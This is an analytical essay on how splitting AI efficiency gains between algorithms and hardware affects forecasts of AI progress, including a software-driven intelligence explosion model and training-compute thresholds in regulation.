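Many of the tools already exist. Saad-Falcon and colleagues have released measurement software for NVIDIA, AMD and Apple chips, and *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) covers 40 models on A100s and H100s. The main extra work would be keeping old models and machines in use and matching the models by score. The comparison would have to leave out closed models, because outsiders can't choose which chip to run them on.

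## What do these comparisons imply for forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters rarely have crossed comparisons to work from, so most take published rates of improvement for chips and algorithms and multiply them. They call the product effective compute. For training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as

effective compute = physical computation × algorithmic efficiency gain

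A developer whose new method needs a third of the operations for the same result has, in effect, three times as many chips.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for algorithms, and round the product down from 11.25. The algorithmic factor is probably the least certain of the three. Epoch AI's best guess for software used in training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Over five years, using 2 instead of 3 would reduce the forecast growth in effective compute from 180,000-fold to 24,000-fold, while using 10 would raise it to 74 million-fold.

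Such errors can move a forecast by years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes an early example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would match human intelligence. Cotra converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training computation and got a median date of 2050. Epoch AI cites an argument that this date may have been over a decade too late because she underestimated algorithmic progress.

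### Counting 4-bit arithmetic twice

Suppose the price of an answer falls fourfold in two years because new chips do twice as many operations per dollar in any given number format, and switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers halves the price again.

One analyst measures each chip in its fastest format and finds a fourfold hardware gain, which accounts for the whole fourfold fall in price over two years. Another measures chips at 8 bits, finds a twofold hardware gain and credits the remaining twofold gain to algorithms. Both methods are defensible. But a forecaster who multiplies the first analyst's hardware gain by the second's algorithmic gain will count the gain from 4-bit arithmetic twice and get an eightfold fall. Over ten years, that error turns a 1,000-fold fall in price into a 33,000-fold one. Even the lower figure is too high, because the number of bits used in the arithmetic can't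 keep halving.

Forecasters make a milder version of the same error when they remove hardware gains at one rate and add them back at another. The price of reaching a fixed science score with open-weight models fell 4.60-fold a year, and dividing by a hardware deflator of 1.30 leaves 3.54 for algorithms. If a forecaster then multiplies 3.54 by the newer chip trend of 1.49, the total becomes 5.27 a year, and after ten years the forecast fall in price would be about four times too large.

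In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues estimate how large a model a user can afford to run on a fixed budget:

affordable model size = budget × operations per dollar × effective parameters per operation

The forecast uses a ninefold yearly fall in inference prices to represent the combined growth in hardware and algorithmic efficiency. Dividing by its hardware rate of 1.4 leaves 6.4 for algorithms. A reader who entered 9 as the algorithmic rate would count the hardware gain twice and get a combined rate of 12.6. The forecast then squares the affordable model size, because a larger model also needs more training data, so the error would grow from 1.4-fold to about twofold for each year of the forecast.

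### When is the total enough?

One reply is that the split between algorithmic and hardware gains doesn't matter for long-run totals. A 4.60-fold annual fall in prices is the same whether it comes from 3.54 × 1.30 or 2.30 × 2.00. The total is enough to answer some important questions, such as whether new AI abilities will remain expensive to use. Toby Ord argues that they will. In response, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that the price of a fixed capability falls fast, and users benefit whatever the cause.

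The reply holds if both gains continue at their past rates and the two figures come from the same total. But one gain may slow without the other. Chip gains reach users through new factories and data centres, while a developer can often run a better algorithm on chips already installed. If chips stopped improving and algorithms didn't slow down, prices would fall 550-fold in five years if algorithmic gains cut them 3.54-fold a year, but only 64-fold if the yearly cut were 2.30-fold.

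The split also matters less if algorithmic progress itself depends on computation. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that researchers' main constraint is the computation available for experiments. In the long run, their model gives

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental computation

where λ measures how much additional experiments help and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. They use it to forecast the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Since algorithms and computation slow down together, halving the growth rate of computation halves that of the time horizon, and the forecaster never needs to separate the two. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, they estimate that AI will reach month-long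 tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend suggests.

This assumption is plausible but strong, since it rules out rapid progress from software alone. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) supports part of it, noting that researchers need computation to develop and test new algorithms. It is harder to establish how much computation they need.

Past data may be unable to settle what would happen if computation stopped growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare two formulas, with A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training computation:

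capability = A × T

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If A and T have always been equal, the two formulas fit history equally well. When A and T are both 100, for example, both formulas give a capability of 10,000. If A then rises to 10,000 while T stays at 100, the first formula gives a hundredfold gain in capability. The second gives no gain, because under it the new algorithms need larger training runs to be useful. The second formula is an extreme version of the finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

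### Tadepalli's intelligence explosion

The split between algorithmic and hardware gains matters most in forecasts that hold computation fixed. The best example is *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026 by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI. It is about a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and progress keeps accelerating without any more chips or human researchers. Better chips can't contribute to such an explosion, so crediting hardware gains to algorithms makes one look more likely than it is.

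Effective compute has a different meaning here. It is the amount of research labour that a fixed stock of inference chips can supply, measured in human researchers:

effective compute = efficiency × physical inference computation

In the model, efficiency is the research output per unit of computation on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips must cover more tasks, so each task gets less computation.

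The test for efficiency is a ratio:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

Tadepalli's baseline growth rate for efficiency is 0.92, or 2.5-fold a year. For research input he uses 0.86, or 2.4-fold a year, based on the growth in staff at leading AI companies. Both rates are natural logarithms of the yearly factor, and their ratio is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

Growth avoids slowing down only if AI efficiency doubles at least once for each doubling of cumulative research effort. At 1.07 doublings, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient. With a fixed number of chips, this supplies about 2.1 times as much automated research labour, slightly more than the next doubling of effort requires. Below 1, each round of progress supplies less research labour than the next round requires, and growth slows down.

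Capability has a similar ratio with the same threshold and a baseline of 3.45, so efficiency is the tighter constraint. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence. The 95% interval for efficiency returns was 0.45 to 2.52, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. He says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on how he chose the ranges.

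The more useful result is that the growth rate of efficiency matters more than any other input. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

### Moving the result across the threshold

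The baseline of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the 3.22-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated from inference prices. The other three estimates, two for training language models and one for training image classifiers, share the rest equally.

In the next table, only the hardware deflator behind the price estimate changes. With the price estimate alone, the published rate gives ln(3.22) ÷ 0.86 = 1.36. The last column gives the recalculated weighted average. Only the 1.07 is Tadepalli's own result.

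| Yearly hardware deflator | Algorithmic factor | Returns from the price estimate alone | Returns from all four estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 3.54 | 1.47 | 1.12 |
| 1.43 (implied by the published estimate) | 3.22 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| 1.49 | 3.09 | 1.31 | 1.04 |
| 1.79 | 2.57 | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| 2.00 | 2.30 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The price estimate alone falls below the threshold only when the deflator is close to 2, but the average of all four estimates falls below it at about 1.6, because the other three are lower. A deflator of 1.79 is above 1.6 and is a reasonable choice, since it is for chips bought over roughly the same months as the price data. Using it is therefore enough to reverse the baseline result. Tadepalli calculates that a policy lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out an explosion at his baseline. Changing the deflator from 1.43 to 1.79 lowers those returns by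 12%.

The shift from 1.07 to 0.94 is at most weak evidence against an explosion, because it is small next to an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Counting computation for experiments as a research input alongside staff has a larger effect, raising the denominator to 1.15 and lowering the returns to 0.80. The choice of models matters even more, because the sample of all open-weight models shows no clear algorithmic gain on the science test.

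The price estimate also includes savings from training small models for longer. In an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips, longer training would use chips that could otherwise run automated researchers. For forecasting such an explosion, 3.22 is probably too high even if the deflator is right.

### Other forecasts from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues test a related condition, mainly using training efficiency. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research input both grow threefold a year, so the returns to research are ln(3) ÷ ln(3), or 1. Acceleration then sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from its models after the index rose about 16 points, or about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration is probably not self-sustaining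 yet, especially since they think the fourfold figure is too high.

Their conclusion also depends on the algorithmic rate. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year and the same growth in research input, the returns would be ln(10) ÷ ln(3), or 2.1. The required gain would then fall to about 7% a point, so a gain of 9% would be enough.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues model inference efficiency separately. More efficient inference lets the same chips run more automated researchers, who can then improve both training and inference. This feedback loop could make acceleration self-sustaining even when better training alone would not. They cite an experiment suggesting that the loop is currently weak. AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

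Genewein and colleagues forecast costs by combining two annual gains in inference efficiency, threefold from algorithms and 1.5-fold from hardware. They conclude that the computation for a fixed task will cost at least four times less each year, even if investment stops growing. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. This forecast assumes that both gains continue for a decade, and it applies to today's tasks, not to those the best models of the 2030s will perform.

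The choice of efficiency measure can affect a forecast more than the rest of the model does. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) bases its forecast on how often efficiency doubles. It contrasts Hernandez and Brown's doubling time of 16 months with the three months implied by a 280-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level performance over two years. The paper warns that these figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures algorithmic efficiency and the second an application's cost.

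### Computation thresholds in policy

Regulators also use computation as a rough measure of what a model can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 training operations as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. A fixed threshold becomes less suitable as hardware and algorithms improve. Cheaper chips let more developers cross it, so it covers models further behind the best ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, so dangerous models could eventually fall below the threshold.

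Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The proposal for domestic regulation would raise it over time so that it covers only a few leading systems. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wants governments to be able to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, which means lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. He cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. After three years, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 4×10^24 at the lower rate, or 5×10^20 at the higher one, to cover the same capability.

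The difficulty of enforcing limits on AI training depends on how fast both algorithms and hardware improve. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a data centre could account for its chips' activity and show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run. If the operations needed for such a run fall threefold a year and new chips are 1.4 times as fast as the previous year's, the chip-hours needed fall 4.2-fold a year, or 74-fold in three years, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

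Governments also have more control over chips than over algorithms. A small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and Barnett thinks that tracking new production is feasible. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that improving algorithms requires computation for experiments, limiting chips would slow both kinds of progress. Otherwise, algorithms could keep improving and the threshold would have to keep falling.

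Training-compute thresholds also leave out inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly might require only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Cheaper inference lowers the cost of that substitution. Inference would also be harder to monitor than training because, by Barnett's account, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few.

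*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can update the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval, and recommends using capability tests to set thresholds. Testing models just below the threshold would show how much they had improved, without anyone having to divide the improvement between chips and algorithms.
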